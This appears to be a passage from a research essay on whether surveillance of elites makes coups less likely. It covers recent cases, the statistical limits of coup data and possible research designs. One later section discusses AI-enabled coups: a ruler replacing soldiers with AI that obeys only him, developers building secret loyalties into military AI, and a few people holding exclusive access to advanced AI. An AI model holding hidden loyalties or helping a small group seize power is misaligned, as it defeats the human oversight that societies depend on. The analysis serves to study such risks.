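
### Missing information or disloyal holders?

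| Case | Who moved | Did the challenger control a security service? | State's capacity to monitor | Warning and response | Main disputed claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, July 2016 | A faction of the armed forces | Not the intelligence agency | High, but limited inside the army | A pilot's warning that afternoon, and partial countermeasures | How far Gülen's movement directed the coup |
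| Kazakhstan, January 2022 | Protesters and violent groups, with alleged help from the KNB's leaders | Yes, if the charges are true | High | No timely warning, according to the president | Whether the KNB's chief plotted or merely failed |
| Russia, June 2023 | Wagner | It had its own army but no intelligence agency | High | Reported days in advance, with no effective response | What Putin knew, and whether generals helped |
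| Niger, July 2023 | The presidential guard | Yes | Low | Unclear | Tiani's motives |
| Niger, August 2026 | Frontline soldiers and special forces | Not the presidential guard | Low | Discontent widely known, but no reported warning of the plan | Whether it was spontaneous |
| China, 2023–2026 | The ruler, against his generals | No known challenger | Very high | Unknown | Whether corruption or disloyalty was the reason |

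The government seems to have lacked information about the plan in two cases, Turkey until the afternoon of the coup and Niger in 2026. More surveillance might have helped in both, but the government would have had to monitor people inside the armed forces in Turkey, and to distinguish a conspiracy from complaints that soldiers were making all over the country in Niger.

In Russia, the information probably existed, but the state did not act on it effectively. Turkey had a somewhat similar problem in the last hours before the coup attempt, when the intelligence chief and the chief of the general staff both knew of a threat before the president did. Better interception would not fix these failures, because they occurred between receiving a warning and responding to it.

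Niger in 2023 is the only one of these cases in which the guardians are known to have been disloyal. The guard's power there came mainly from having armed men around the president, not from intercepting messages, so the case supports the guardianship dilemma in general more than the specific fear that a surveillance agency will turn on its ruler. Kazakhstan would be a clear example of a surveillance agency doing so if outsiders could check the evidence from Massimov's trial.

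A more recent allegation, in Indonesia, does concern an interception system. On 3 November 2026, police confirmed the arrest of Listyo Sigit Prabowo, national police chief from 2021 to 2026, and two other officers. According to The Straits Times' *Indonesia arrests ex-police chief Listyo for alleged wiretapping of Prabowo* (2026), investigators allege that the men entered the phone numbers of President Prabowo Subianto and other officials into the police interception system and deleted the logs in October. If that is true, logging every search did not protect the president, because the suspects could erase the logs. The case came to light when an officer who knew about the wiretapping reported it.

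It is much less certain whether this was part of an attempt to seize power. On the day police confirmed the arrests, a senior minister said that investigators had found no sign of one. Three weeks later, police had charged Listyo with treason (Perwitasari, 2026, *Indonesia Charges Ex-Police Chief with Treason Aimed at Undermining President*). According to AP's *Indonesia dismisses 2 counterterrorism officers over alleged plot against Prabowo government*, the alleged aim was to keep him in office as police chief and influence politics, and officers had also followed possible candidates for his job. The president also said that Listyo wanted to kill him, but presented no evidence in public (Fakti.bg, 2026, *Indonesia’s president*). The police force making the accusations has a new chief, so rivalry within it may have influenced the case.

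In three of the coups and mutinies, the challengers faced a loss of position. Turkish officers could expect dismissal in August, Prigozhin was about to lose control of Wagner, and Bazoum reportedly planned to replace Tiani. This fits the idea that an expected purge provokes a coup, but rulers also tend to move against people they already distrust, and some of these men might have rebelled anyway. The threat of a purge also does not always provoke an attempt. Chinese generals watched Xi remove their colleagues for more than two years without any confirmed attempt against him, perhaps because surveillance and rivalry made it too risky to approach one another.

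Even a ruler who has accurate information from loyal subordinates can misread it. During the attempted coup in Benin on 7 December 2025, soldiers announced on television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Vanguard's *Benin hunts soldiers behind failed coup* (2025) reports that the Republican Guard fought the plotters at his residence. Loyal troops defeated them with help from Nigeria's air force and French special forces, according to Vanguard's *Benin jails around 30 people, mostly soldiers, over foiled coup attempt* (2025). That morning, a lieutenant colonel wrote "Congratulations Mr. President" in a WhatsApp group that included the coup's leader.

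Benin Web TV (2026) reports that the officer went on trial in June 2026. He admitted sending the message but said he did it to protect himself, because he was on bad terms with the coup leader, had seen an armoured vehicle in his street and believed the coup had succeeded. Software that searched officers' messages would have flagged him at once, but it could not have determined whether he supported the coup or was afraid of its leader.

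## Why have coup data not settled the question?

A lieutenant colonel's WhatsApp message can help explain the events of one day in Benin, but finding out whether surveillance makes coups rarer in general requires comparing many countries over many years. Several lists of coups cover the whole period since the Second World War, so something other than a lack of lists has held researchers back.

### Too few coups to compare

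Suppose that an autocracy has a 3 percent chance of a coup attempt each year, and that surveillance of insiders halves it to 1.5 percent. To detect this difference, a researcher needs the following number of country-years with surveillance and the same number without it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly risks. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 percent level, which keeps the chance of finding an effect that does not exist to one in twenty. The 0.84 comes from asking for 80 percent power, meaning a four in five chance of detecting an effect that does exist. The square brackets contain the variation due to chance. With the two risks filled in:

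n = 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0148) / 0.000225 ≈ 1,530

The study therefore needs about 3,060 country-years, with about 46 attempts in one group and 23 in the other. Frantz and colleagues' survival panel had roughly 1,080, judging from its 41 collapses at a rate of 3.8 percent a year. A study of that size would detect the halving only about 38 percent of the time. Its estimate would also have to reach about 1.8 percentage points to be statistically significant, but the true effect is 1.5, so any significant reduction it found would be exaggerated.

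The required number grows quickly under less favourable assumptions:

| Yearly risk without and with surveillance | Share of country-years with surveillance | Country-years needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 1.5% | One half | 3,060 |
| 3% and 1.5% | One fifth | 3,850 |
| 1.5% and 0.75% | One half | 6,200 |
| 3% and 2.4% | One half | 22,900 |

The third row may be closest to present conditions, because recorded attempts fell to little more than 1 percent of country-years after 2010. That decline also leaves fewer coups to study, which makes its causes harder to identify.

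These figures assume that every country-year is independent of the others, which is far from true. China in 2012 had the same ruling party as in 2011, much the same army and nearly the same system of censorship, so the second year adds little to what the first year showed. If a regime's surveillance never changes, the required sample grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of years observed per regime, and ρ (rho) measures how similar outcomes are within a regime, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Frantz and colleagues' regressions used 929 country-years from 82 regimes, or about 11 each. If regimes' yearly risks averaged 2.25 percent with a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, ρ would be 0.03. The factor would then be 1.31, and the 929 country-years would carry about as much information as 710 independent ones.

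Watching the same regimes for longer does not solve this problem. However many years researchers add, 82 regimes can provide the equivalent of at most 82 divided by 0.03, or about 2,730 independent observations, which is still short of 3,060. The real limit is higher, because years far apart resemble each other less than neighbouring years do. But new regimes, or regimes that change their surveillance, add much more information than another year of data on the same regimes with unchanged surveillance.

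A within-regime study would need far more data, roughly 16,500 country-years (3,060 divided by 0.185) if surveillance of insiders varied as little within regimes as Frantz and colleagues' index does. With about 63 autocracies a year, collecting that much data would take about 260 years.

Older data are of limited help. Coups were common during the Cold War, but no government then had spyware or facial recognition. Secret police existed, but Mehrl and colleagues counted only 31 new agencies in 3,759 country-years, or fewer than one per hundred. A study that relies on changes in protection therefore has to link one rare event, the creation of an agency, to another, a coup.

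### Plots that never reach the lists

Even a very long series would count the wrong thing if it left out foiled plots. The number of overt attempts, A, depends on the number of plots, P, and the share that the security services foil, f:

A = P × (1 − f)

Suppose a group of countries has 10 coup plots in one decade and the authorities foil half of them, leaving five overt attempts. In the next decade, surveillance frightens more insiders into conspiring and the number of plots rises to 20, but the authorities foil 80 percent of them, leaving four overt attempts. A list of attempts would show a slight decline even though the number of plots had doubled.

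Attempts would also fall from five to four if plots dropped from 10 to eight and the authorities still foiled half. The two situations carry very different risks. If the security services become less effective, or their chief changes sides, and they foil only half of all plots, the country with 20 plots will have 10 attempts, while the country with eight will still have four.

Counting foiled plots as well would distinguish the two situations only if the count were reasonably complete. In the example, the authorities foiled five plots in the first decade and 16 in the second. If outsiders heard of three in each decade, the recorded total of plots and attempts would still fall, from eight to seven.

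The Cline Center lists 880 overt coups, successful or not, and 281 conspiracies. Nobody knows what share of plots governments foil, but if it were half, there would be 880 foiled plots, about three times the number listed. The count of conspiracies is also unusually sensitive to revision. It has risen by 37 percent, from 205, since the version that ended in 2023, while the count of successful coups has risen by less than 7 percent.

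The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) describes a list that distinguishes successful coups, failed attempts, plots and alleged plots. Separating plots from alleged plots is useful, but the coders still depend largely on what governments make public.

### Rulers in danger buy more protection

Even if researchers had enough coups to study and a complete record of plots, they would still have to deal with reverse causation. The risk of a coup affects surveillance as well as the other way round, because a ruler who fears his generals has more reason to spy on them.

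Imagine that half of all rulers are in danger, with a yearly coup risk of 8 percent, and the other half are safe, with a risk of 2 percent. Surveillance halves the risk for anyone who buys it. Four in five endangered rulers buy it, but only one in five safe rulers does. The average risks are then:

- with surveillance: (0.8 × 4%) + (0.2 × 1%) = 3.4%
- without surveillance: (0.2 × 8%) + (0.8 × 2%) = 3.2%

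A simple comparison would make surveillance appear to raise the risk of a coup slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 percent, even though it halves the risk for every ruler who uses it. Adding more country-years would not correct this error, because it would only confirm the same two percentages.

Researchers try to correct for this by adjusting for signs of danger, such as protest or a recession. But rulers also act on things that no dataset contains, such as a commander's tone in a meeting.

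Secret police can also look more effective than they are, because the rulers most likely to create them have already concentrated power and may be safer to begin with. But Mehrl and colleagues also found that secret police tend to appear where protest is more common, though the estimate is imprecise. Since protest seems to encourage coups, this would make an agency look less effective than it is. The net error could go in either direction.

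A correction that works for one kind of protection may not work for another. When Mehrl and colleagues applied the same models to rival armed forces, the association with protest turned negative, and how much power the ruler had concentrated no longer mattered. Research on presidential guards therefore can't show the size of the error in research on surveillance, or even its direction.

### An estimate from 10,764 country-years

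Baker and colleagues try to learn more from coup data by estimating the coordination model directly. They use the Cline Center's data on about 130 countries, including democracies, from 1950 to 2021. Of the 10,764 country-years, 463 had a failed coup and 376 a successful one.

They estimate two hidden quantities for each country-year: the benefit of a successful coup, b, and the average strength of a regime with the country's characteristics, z. An attempt occurs whenever b is above zero, and it succeeds if the regime's actual strength is no greater than the threshold θ*. With the costs of failure fixed at 1, the chances are:

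chance of an attempt = Φ(Xβ)

chance of success, given b = Φ(θ* − z)

X stands for characteristics such as income and growth in the previous year, β for their estimated weights, and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution. The separation is attractive because a fall in the number of coups could mean that fewer people wanted one or that regimes had become harder to overthrow.

Protest is associated with a greater incentive to attempt a coup (coefficient 0.176, standard error 0.056). For a country with the sample average 7.8 percent chance of an attempt, this implies that twice as much protest would raise the chance to a little under 10 percent. Higher income, faster growth, democracy and an older regime are all associated with weaker incentives. Baker and colleagues do not claim any of these associations is causal. They could not include a full set of fixed effects for countries and years,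 so the estimates partly compare countries that differ in many other ways.

More coup-proofing is associated with a weaker regime, with coefficients from −0.18 to −0.43 in the simple version of the model and −0.11 in the preferred full version. Baker and colleagues suggest that coup-proofing may be a symptom of weakness, because governments in greater danger adopt more of it. The model does not remove this reverse causation, so the result does not show that coup-proofing makes rulers easier to overthrow.

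The model also rules out deterrence by assumption. To separate two things they can't observe, a regime's strength and the benefits of a coup, Baker and colleagues assume that coup-proofing affects only strength. Attempts in the model depend only on benefits, so coup-proofing can't affect them. When they relax this assumption in a robustness check, they find almost no association between coup-proofing and attempts. One standard deviation more coup-proofing is associated with a yearly chance of an attempt about 0.1 percentage points lower, with a 95 percent interval from 0.9 lower to 0.7 higher. The same problem could be hiding a protective effect in this estimate.

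Baker and colleagues then use the model to ask how the history of coups would have differed if some characteristic had been one standard deviation higher. These simulations cover the 5,076 country-years with complete data, 398 of which had a coup:

| Outcome | Observed | With more coup-proofing | With more reliable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempts | 398 | 398 | 398 |
| Successful | 173 | 199.9 | 173.4 |
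| Failed | 225 | 198.1 | 224.6 |
| Failed despite broad support | 3 | Not reported | 1.2 |

The last column comes closest to addressing surveillance, but it shows what happens when potential plotters know more about the regime, whereas surveillance gives the regime more information about the plotters. If surveillance made officers afraid to talk, the plotters' information would get worse. The number of attempts stays at 398 because information enters the model only after an attempt has begun and so can't discourage one. The result therefore doesn't show that surveillance would leave the number of attempts unchanged.

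The simulation also assumes that everything else stays fixed, including economic growth and the age of the regime, though better information might change those too. Almost no data exist on how many people joined each coup, so Baker and colleagues assume that at least 90 percent of potential participants joined a coup coded as popular and at most 10 percent joined one coded as conspiratorial. When they move these limits to 80 and 20 percent, the estimated effect of reliable information shrinks from −0.093 to −0.024 and is no longer significant. The one visible change in the table, fewer failed coups with broad support, is based on three cases.

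None of the 198 conspiratorial cases in the whole sample succeeded. Most were probably plots that the authorities stopped, not overt attempts that few people joined, because the Cline Center codes thwarted conspiracies as a separate outcome and lists 205 of them up to 2023. If all 198 are foiled plots, the success rate of overt attempts in these data is 59 percent, not the 45 percent that the model is meant to explain. The estimate of information quality would also partly reflect a coding rule, because it depends on how often small coups succeed and large ones fail, and foiled plots fail by definition.

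It is also unclear from the model why coups have become rarer. In both versions, the incentive to attempt one falls over time, even after Baker and colleagues adjust for income, growth and political institutions. With the same adjustments, regime strength rises by a statistically significant 0.017 a year in the simple version, but by 0.003 in the full version, which is not significant. Neither version includes a measure of digital repression, so even a clear trend would not show whether surveillance had caused it.

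### Scores given in hindsight

Studies that do measure digital repression rely mostly on expert scores, which have the same hindsight problem as the V-Party scores. The Digital Society Project released its first dataset in 2019, with scores going back to 2000, so the experts who scored Tunisia for 2010 already knew that the regime had fallen soon afterwards. Using the previous year's score, as Frantz and colleagues do, does not prevent this, because the experts scored that year in hindsight too.

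Even a small bias could matter. Suppose that digital repression has no effect on regime collapse, but hindsight lowers the average score for the year before a collapse by h. In a simple linear regression, the false effect would be:

−h × p(1 − p) / s²

Here p is the yearly risk of collapse and s is the standard deviation of the scores. With Frantz and colleagues' values of p = 0.038 and s = 0.82, and with h = 0.25, the result is −1.4 percentage points, close to their pooled estimate of −1.3. A hindsight error of less than a third of a standard deviation would therefore be enough to produce their result, though this does not prove that it did.

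Frantz and colleagues' index also averages six practices, which could have opposite effects on insiders. Monitoring might expose a conspiracy, while a shutdown might anger officers whose families have businesses that depend on the internet. If monitoring lowered the risk of a coup as much as shutdowns raised it, a regression on the combined index could show no effect.

Using the monitoring item alone would help only a little, because it does not record which of its own officials the state watches. It also covers monitoring by "the government or its agents", which groups the ruler with his security chief, so it does not show who controls the tool.

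Outside checks on the index are hard to find. The two independent counts of internet shutdowns match it poorly and have a correlation of just 0.24 with each other, even though millions of people notice a shutdown. No comparable count exists for the surveillance of generals.

### What more years of data would cure

More years would reduce the errors that come from chance. They would also bring in the African coups since 2020 and more governments that have started or expanded surveillance, which matters more than further observations of regimes that never change. But the expected squared error of an estimate has two parts:

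expected squared error = bias² + s²/n

Here s²/n is the part due to chance, which shrinks as the number of independent observations, n, grows, while the bias stays the same. Suppose that surveillance lowers the yearly risk of a coup by 1.5 percentage points, but reverse causation hides one point of that, so that studies find a reduction of 0.5 on average. With a standard error of 0.9, a typical 95 percent interval runs from −2.3 to +1.3, which includes the true effect of −1.5. With 16 times as much data, the standard error falls to about 0.23 and the interval runs from −0.9 to −0.1, which excludes the true effect.

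Dealing with reverse causation therefore requires a different research design, in which something other than danger to the ruler determines who gets surveillance. Some hidden plots might come to light if a regime falls and its archives open, but the regimes best at foiling plots may be the last to fall. Hindsight would affect future scores less if experts rated each year promptly and nobody revised the ratings later.

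More years of the existing scores would not show who controls surveillance. Suppose that the yearly risk of a coup is 3 percent without surveillance, 2 percent where the ruler controls it, and 4 percent where the security chief does. If the two arrangements are equally common, the average effect of surveillance is zero. In a dataset that does not distinguish them, more years of data would narrow the margin of error around zero but would not reveal either effect.

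## Which data, natural experiments and indicators could show the effect of advanced AI?

Who controls a surveillance system will matter even more if the system runs on advanced AI. Cameras and spyware collect material that people have to sort, so a ruler who watches his generals depends on many analysts. AI can do much of the sorting and could search the messages of an entire elite for signs of a conspiracy. The ruler or a security chief could also restrict access to the system to a handful of people.

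These changes support two opposing hypotheses. The protection hypothesis is that AI makes insiders less likely to seize power, because they expect the ruler to catch them. The takeover hypothesis is that AI makes insiders more likely to seize power, because whoever controls the AI needs fewer accomplices. Both could be true in the same country if AI deterred most insiders but tempted the few who controlled it.

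### Sorting with fewer people

If a state intercepted the messages of 5,000 senior officers and officials, each of whom sent 100 a day, it would have 500,000 messages to read daily. If an analyst could read 2,000 a day, the state would need 250 analysts, any of whom might warn a friend. If software passed on only one message in a thousand, one analyst could read the remaining 500 in a morning.

Video surveillance footage in China is already becoming easier to search. Antena 3's *Algoritmul care te vede înainte să te miști*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times analysis, describes new Hikvision products that let an operator search footage with a written request, such as "a woman wearing a red hat". The older system could find footage automatically only if the operator had a matching picture. People in the industry say early installations included areas around military sites and government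 buildings.

It is less certain that such tools improve political control. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) write in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that AI gives older tools more speed, scale and adaptability. But they point out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as digital control has deepened.

A search for plotters would produce many false alarms because plotters are rare. If ten of the 5,000 insiders are plotting, and the software flags 90 percent of plotters and 2 percent of everyone else, it will flag nine plotters and about 100 innocent people, so only about 8 percent of those flagged will be plotters.

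RAND's *The Future of China's AI-Driven Internal Security*, which summarises a review of writings by China's security agencies, also warns that acting on early signs increases false positives. It adds that centralised platforms create single points of failure and that local officials still have strong incentives to manipulate the data.

### Chinese software that checks on officials

China's discipline agencies already use software to check on officials, and they publicise the results. The commentator 马江博说趋势 (2026), in *用AI查贪官* ("Using AI to Catch Corrupt Officials"), describes a system in Zhejiang province that connects 153 databases and runs more than 2,900 models on 6.4 billion records of how officials use their powers. By August 2025 it had issued 198,000 red alerts. The authorities reported that 73 percent of these proved correct, which means about 53,000 did not.

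Most of this software compares records using rules that people wrote. In the city of Ningbo, for example, it exposed a village official who drew unemployment benefit while receiving a government subsidy for his post. According to the commentary, large language models (AI systems that analyse and generate text) mostly help with guidance and paperwork, investigators make the decisions, and there is no single national platform.

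The 73 percent figure is a poor guide to how well AI would find conspirators, because investigators can confirm a double payment by comparing two lists but have no such record to check whether a general is disloyal.

AI had a larger role in the case of Feng Jiang, who managed state assets in Zhejiang. Software re-examined old tenders and flagged possible bid-rigging because the winning bidder's scores were unusually high. Authorities detained Feng in January 2025, and a court later sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. NDTV's *China Enlists AI To Sniff Out Corruption In Public Bidding* reports that eight government agencies issued guidelines in February 2026 for wider use of AI in tendering, including to supervise the committees that review bids.

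AI could save investigators a lot of time, but the evidence is thin. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* describes a case in which the language model DeepSeek traced bribes through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, compared with three months by hand. That would be about 30 times as fast, but the commentary gives no source for the comparison.

A system in the city of Chongqing comes closer to monitoring political loyalty. *科技赋能政治监督* (2026), an article in the discipline agency's newspaper, 中国纪检监察报, reports that the system tracks the "political ecology" of 255 party committees using information from 27 agencies, including audits, inspections and personnel decisions. It had issued 323 warnings by August 2026. The article calls the system digital and does not mention AI. It gives a total of about 57,000 pieces of information, or some 220 per committee, and so low a number suggests that they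 are official reports rather than intercepted messages.

In Yang (2026), *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*, the scholar Liu Yi calls for more intrusive analysis, using platforms that link officials' money flows, shareholdings and family ties. Software that maps such networks to expose bribery could also map friendships among officers. But none of these accounts describes AI reading generals' private messages to find a coup plot, so that use remains a projection.

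### A coup with fewer accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues in detail for the takeover hypothesis. Anyone who seizes power has so far needed many people to cooperate, it argues, and advanced AI could remove this need by doing the work of soldiers and officials. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later adopts. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

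"Coup" here includes auto-coups. An army of machines that obeyed only the ruler would protect him from his generals. AI systems secretly loyal to someone else, or exclusive access to advanced AI, are more dangerous to him, because a security chief or a technician could have either without his knowledge.

Needing fewer accomplices also makes a plot easier to hide. If each of n conspirators has an independent chance t of telling the authorities, the chance that nobody does is:

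(1 − t)ⁿ

If each member of a plot independently has a 5 percent chance of revealing it, a plot with ten members stays secret 60 percent of the time, and one with 100 members only 0.6 percent of the time. In Turkey in 2016, the warning came from a pilot who had been ordered to take part. A coup that used AI instead of pilots would remove that source of warnings.

These scenarios are forecasts, not descriptions of past coups, and official Chinese statements contradict one of their premises. War on the Rocks reports that the Chinese army's newspaper consistently assigns final authority to human commanders, even when machines sort data and draft options. These statements describe official doctrine and do not show how the army would use AI in a crisis.

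### Who fell, and why?

To test the two hypotheses, researchers need to know which insiders lost their posts. The best starting point for civilians is WhoGov, a dataset that Nyrup and Bramwell introduced in *Who Governs?* (2020). It lists cabinet members in July of every year from 1966 to 2023, and Nyrup and Bramwell now cover 50,197 people in 177 countries. Nuffield College, which distributes the data, offers one file on individuals and another with totals for each country and year. Researchers can use the first to calculate turnover:

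turnover = 1 − (last July's ministers who are still in the cabinet) / (all of last July's ministers)

If 24 of 30 ministers remain from one July to the next, turnover is 20 percent. But a minister who serves for six months has an even chance of being in office in July, so the figure misses some of the shortest careers. It also doesn't show why people left. Comparing July 2023 with July 2024 would show that China had a new defence minister, but not that the party had expelled the old one for bribery.

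*Paths to Power* (Nyrup, Knutsen and colleagues, 2025) adds the social profiles of 44,789 cabinet members in 141 countries up to 2021. These profiles could show whether a ruler who gains better surveillance removes members of one social group more than others.

Cabinet lists omit most generals and intelligence officers, so researchers would have to compile lists of commanders from promotions, speeches and attendance at meetings. Very few countries publish one combined list of their senior officials, according to OpenSanctions' *As the CIA closes The World Factbook, we’re opening our global map* (2026).

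Purge records need to separate confirmed cases from suspected ones. CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* counts 36 Chinese generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who are missing or possibly purged because they missed meetings that observers expected them to attend. Officers can also miss meetings because of illness, so the true number of purges is probably between 36 and 101.

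The reasons for a purge are harder to establish. The Wall Street Journal's *Xi’s Enforcers Are Hunting Down Officials Who Consult Mystics and Borrow* analyses party statements on more than 940 punished officials, published from 2013 to May 2026. The accusations were at first mainly of bribery, embezzlement and adultery, and later included forming factions and defying Xi's directives. Researchers could classify statements from other regimes in the same way. However, according to *China Monitor #3* from the CECC, a United States congressional commission, the party often punishes officials for disloyalty but calls it corruption. The statements therefore show the reasons the party chose to announce, which may differ from what it knew.

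Defections need their own list, with the date, the person's post and whether they had access to a surveillance system. For foiled plots, trial files and archives could show who gave the first warning and whether it came from an informer or an intercepted message. They can also help estimate how many plots remain hidden. If one list contains a plots, another contains b, and c appear in both, the estimated total is:

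N = (a × b) / c

Suppose a fallen regime's archive records 40 foiled plots and newspapers reported 20, ten of which are also in the archive. The estimated total is 80 plots (40 × 20 ÷ 10), although the two sources name only 50. The formula assumes that being in one list does not affect a plot's chance of being in the other. But the most secret plots are likely to be missing from both, so the true number would probably be higher than 80.

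Researchers also need a register of who controls each surveillance system. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) offers a useful template. It traces six AI systems, including one in China and one in Russia, through ten stages that include procurement, integration with other systems, oversight and built-in safeguards such as audit logs. A register entry could state that the interior ministry bought a system in 2022, the presidential guard gained access in 2024, and only the ministry's technicians can alter the logs.

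That last detail would be hard to get without leaked documents or a defector. Sania and her co-authors acknowledge gaps in their public sources and find that centralised systems in security and military institutions often have no formal oversight.

These records would also let researchers study outcomes more common than coups. If 20 percent of security chiefs lose their posts each year and surveillance halves that rate, a study needs about 200 country-years with surveillance and 200 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a halving of a 3 percent annual coup risk, it needs about 1,530 of each. But turnover is only indirect evidence about coups, because a ruler may dismiss his security chief because he is strong enough to do so or because he is afraid.

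### Staggered imports of surveillance systems

Governments buy surveillance systems in different years, so researchers can compare regimes that have just received one with regimes that will receive a similar one later. Carrozza and colleagues describe ready-to-use packages that exporters sell, often to governments that could not have built them. Researchers would compare coup attempts, defections and dismissals of security chiefs before and after delivery.

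The protection hypothesis predicts fewer coup attempts and defections after the AI system is delivered. The takeover hypothesis predicts more coup attempts by the agency that runs the system, even if other insiders make fewer. Researchers therefore need to record who led each attempt as well as how many there were.

Martínez Pérez comes closest to this design, though he does not study coups. He expects surveillance to increase party cohesion less in older parties than in newer ones. A similar comparison could show whether the effect of surveillance on coups depends on how well established the ruling party is.

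Regressions that estimate how surveillance systems affect coup risk can go wrong when they use early buyers as a comparison group for later ones. Suppose a system lowers the risk of a coup by one percentage point in its first year and by another point each year after. When a second regime buys a system, its risk falls by one point, but the earlier buyer's risk falls by another point in the same year, so the comparison shows no effect. Researchers can avoid this by comparing new buyers only with regimes that have not yet bought a system.

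The main threat to the design is reverse causation, because rulers choose when to buy the systems. Delivery delays would provide a better comparison. For example, two regimes might sign contracts in the same year but receive their systems two years apart because the supplier had a backlog. The comparison would be unreliable if their coup risks had begun to diverge before the first delivery.

The type of system also matters. Researchers should analyse city cameras separately from tools that intercept calls or search officials' records.

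### Sanctions, leaks and export controls

A ruler can also lose surveillance tools for reasons that have nothing to do with his generals. In July 2015, hackers published internal files from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. In November 2021, the United States restricted exports to NSO Group, the company that makes the Pegasus spyware. Researchers could compare regimes that relied on the affected company with regimes that used a different supplier. Leaked customer records would help identify which regimes used which supplier.

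If monitoring protects rulers, regimes that lose it should have more coup attempts and defections. If monitoring mainly helps the agency that runs it to seize power, coup attempts by that agency should fall after the regime loses it.

A sanction does not automatically switch off software that a government already has, so researchers also need to measure how much use declined. They can then scale the result:

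effect of losing the tool = (change in coup risk) / (change in the share of regimes without the tool)

If the sanction causes 30 percent of the affected regimes to lose the spyware, and the average yearly coup risk across all affected regimes rises by 0.6 percentage points, the estimated effect of losing it is 0.6/0.3, or two percentage points. With only a few dozen client governments, this estimate would be very imprecise, so defections and dismissals would be more practical outcomes to study than coups.

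The main threat to this approach is that the shock may affect coups in other ways. Sanctions on a supplier may coincide with cuts in aid to its clients, and officers may take the sanctions as a sign that foreign governments would accept a new ruler. A leak tells insiders that the state has been watching them. They may then stop using their phones while the spyware still works, or conclude that the ruler does not trust them. A change in coups after a leak would reflect both these reactions and any loss of access.

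For advanced AI, the equivalent shocks would be controls on computer chips or a company's decision to cut off a government's access to its models. Cutting off access would be easier to study, because a chip shortage can also harm the wider economy and anger officers for other reasons.

### When a ruler dies suddenly

Nobody chooses when a ruler dies suddenly of natural causes. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken 2005) used leaders' deaths from illness and accidents to study economic growth. A study of surveillance could count coup attempts and open splits in the year after such deaths, and compare regimes that monitored their elites heavily with those that did not.

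This design could help to show whether surveillance reduces opposition among elites or only frightens them into hiding it. If surveillance has removed the ruler's opponents or won them over, heavily monitored regimes should have fewer splits after his death. If it has only made them hide their opposition, those regimes could have more. The takeover hypothesis more specifically predicts that whoever runs the monitoring system will take power unusually often, by a coup or by controlling the choice of successor.

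The main threat to validity is that how closely a regime watches its elite is not random, even if the timing of its ruler's death is. Regimes that monitor heavily may also have stronger parties or clearer rules of succession. Researchers can compare coup risk before and after each death, which removes fixed differences between regimes, but a strong party might still reduce the effect of the death.

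There would also be few cases. If six of 20 rulers' deaths under heavy monitoring led to splits, compared with three of 20 in the other group, the rates would be 30 and 15 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about 10 points lower under heavy monitoring to 40 points higher. Researchers should exclude deaths after long illnesses, because insiders who know that a ruler is dying can prepare, and those with access to his messages may learn it first.

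### When a system changes hands

The most direct test of the takeover hypothesis would be a transfer of the same system from one agency to another. The amount of surveillance stays roughly constant while its controller changes. Researchers could then calculate:

(change in plots by the new controller) − (change in plots by other insiders)

This is a difference-in-differences comparison, as in Xu's study of Chinese counties. The takeover hypothesis predicts a positive result and fewer plots by the agency that lost the system. If the system protects the ruler no matter who runs it, a transfer between equally capable agencies should make little difference. If it protects him only when he sees the information himself, plots by all agencies should fall when his own office takes control.

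Governments already change who has authority over officers. Turkey placed its intelligence agency under the president in 2017 and allowed it to investigate the armed forces. In China, The Strategist's *Xi’s latest moves show corruption is still a big military problem* (2025) reports that Xi is bringing the army's political apparatus under its disciplinary arm. Neither is a clean example, because Turkey expanded one agency's powers, and China moved responsibility for supervising officers, not control of a particular surveillance system.

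The main threat to validity is that rulers move these systems because they distrust the agency that has them. An intelligence chief who expects to lose his system might attempt a coup first, and a dataset that used the formal transfer date would count that coup as happening before the change. Researchers should therefore date the change from its announcement or the first credible report of it. Transfers that follow a long-planned merger of ministries may be very rare, but they would be more informative than those that follow a scandal.

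### Warning signs in a single regime

An analyst who follows one country has to rely on indicators. The table lists some that bear on whether insiders are becoming more or less likely to seize power.

| Indicator | Sign of lower risk | Sign of higher risk | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can audit the ruler's own monitoring | A separate body can read logs that the operators cannot alter | The operators audit themselves | The auditor may be working with the operators |
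| Access to the most capable AI | Rival agencies have it and report on one another | One chief and a few technicians have it | Rivals may form an alliance |
| The ruler's sources of information | Several agencies and independent reports | One security agency | Several agencies may repeat the same false report |
| Turnover of security chiefs | Regular, scheduled changes | Sudden dismissals, or a chief whom the ruler cannot replace | Long service may reflect trust or weakness |
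| Purges without overt attempts | The ruler removes real plotters early | Insiders fear that they will be next | Both produce the same public record |
| Leaks about investigations | Rare | Officials learn early that they are targets | Some leaks are invented |
| Automation of armed units | The ruler alone controls the machines | A security chief or developer controls them | A hidden loyalty may be impossible to see |

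Relying on one source of information can be dangerous even if it is accurate. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, warn that heavy censorship can make a government completely dependent on its security services for information, and that the services can exploit this dependence. AI would reduce it only if the ruler could check the AI's conclusions without asking the people who run it.

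Several of these readings are ambiguous, as China shows. The purges left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin on the Central Military Commission. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reported that Zhang was both the commission's vice-chairman and the head of its anti-corruption body. That gave Xi a deputy who knew a great deal about other officers, but it also gave Zhang both high military rank and control over investigations.

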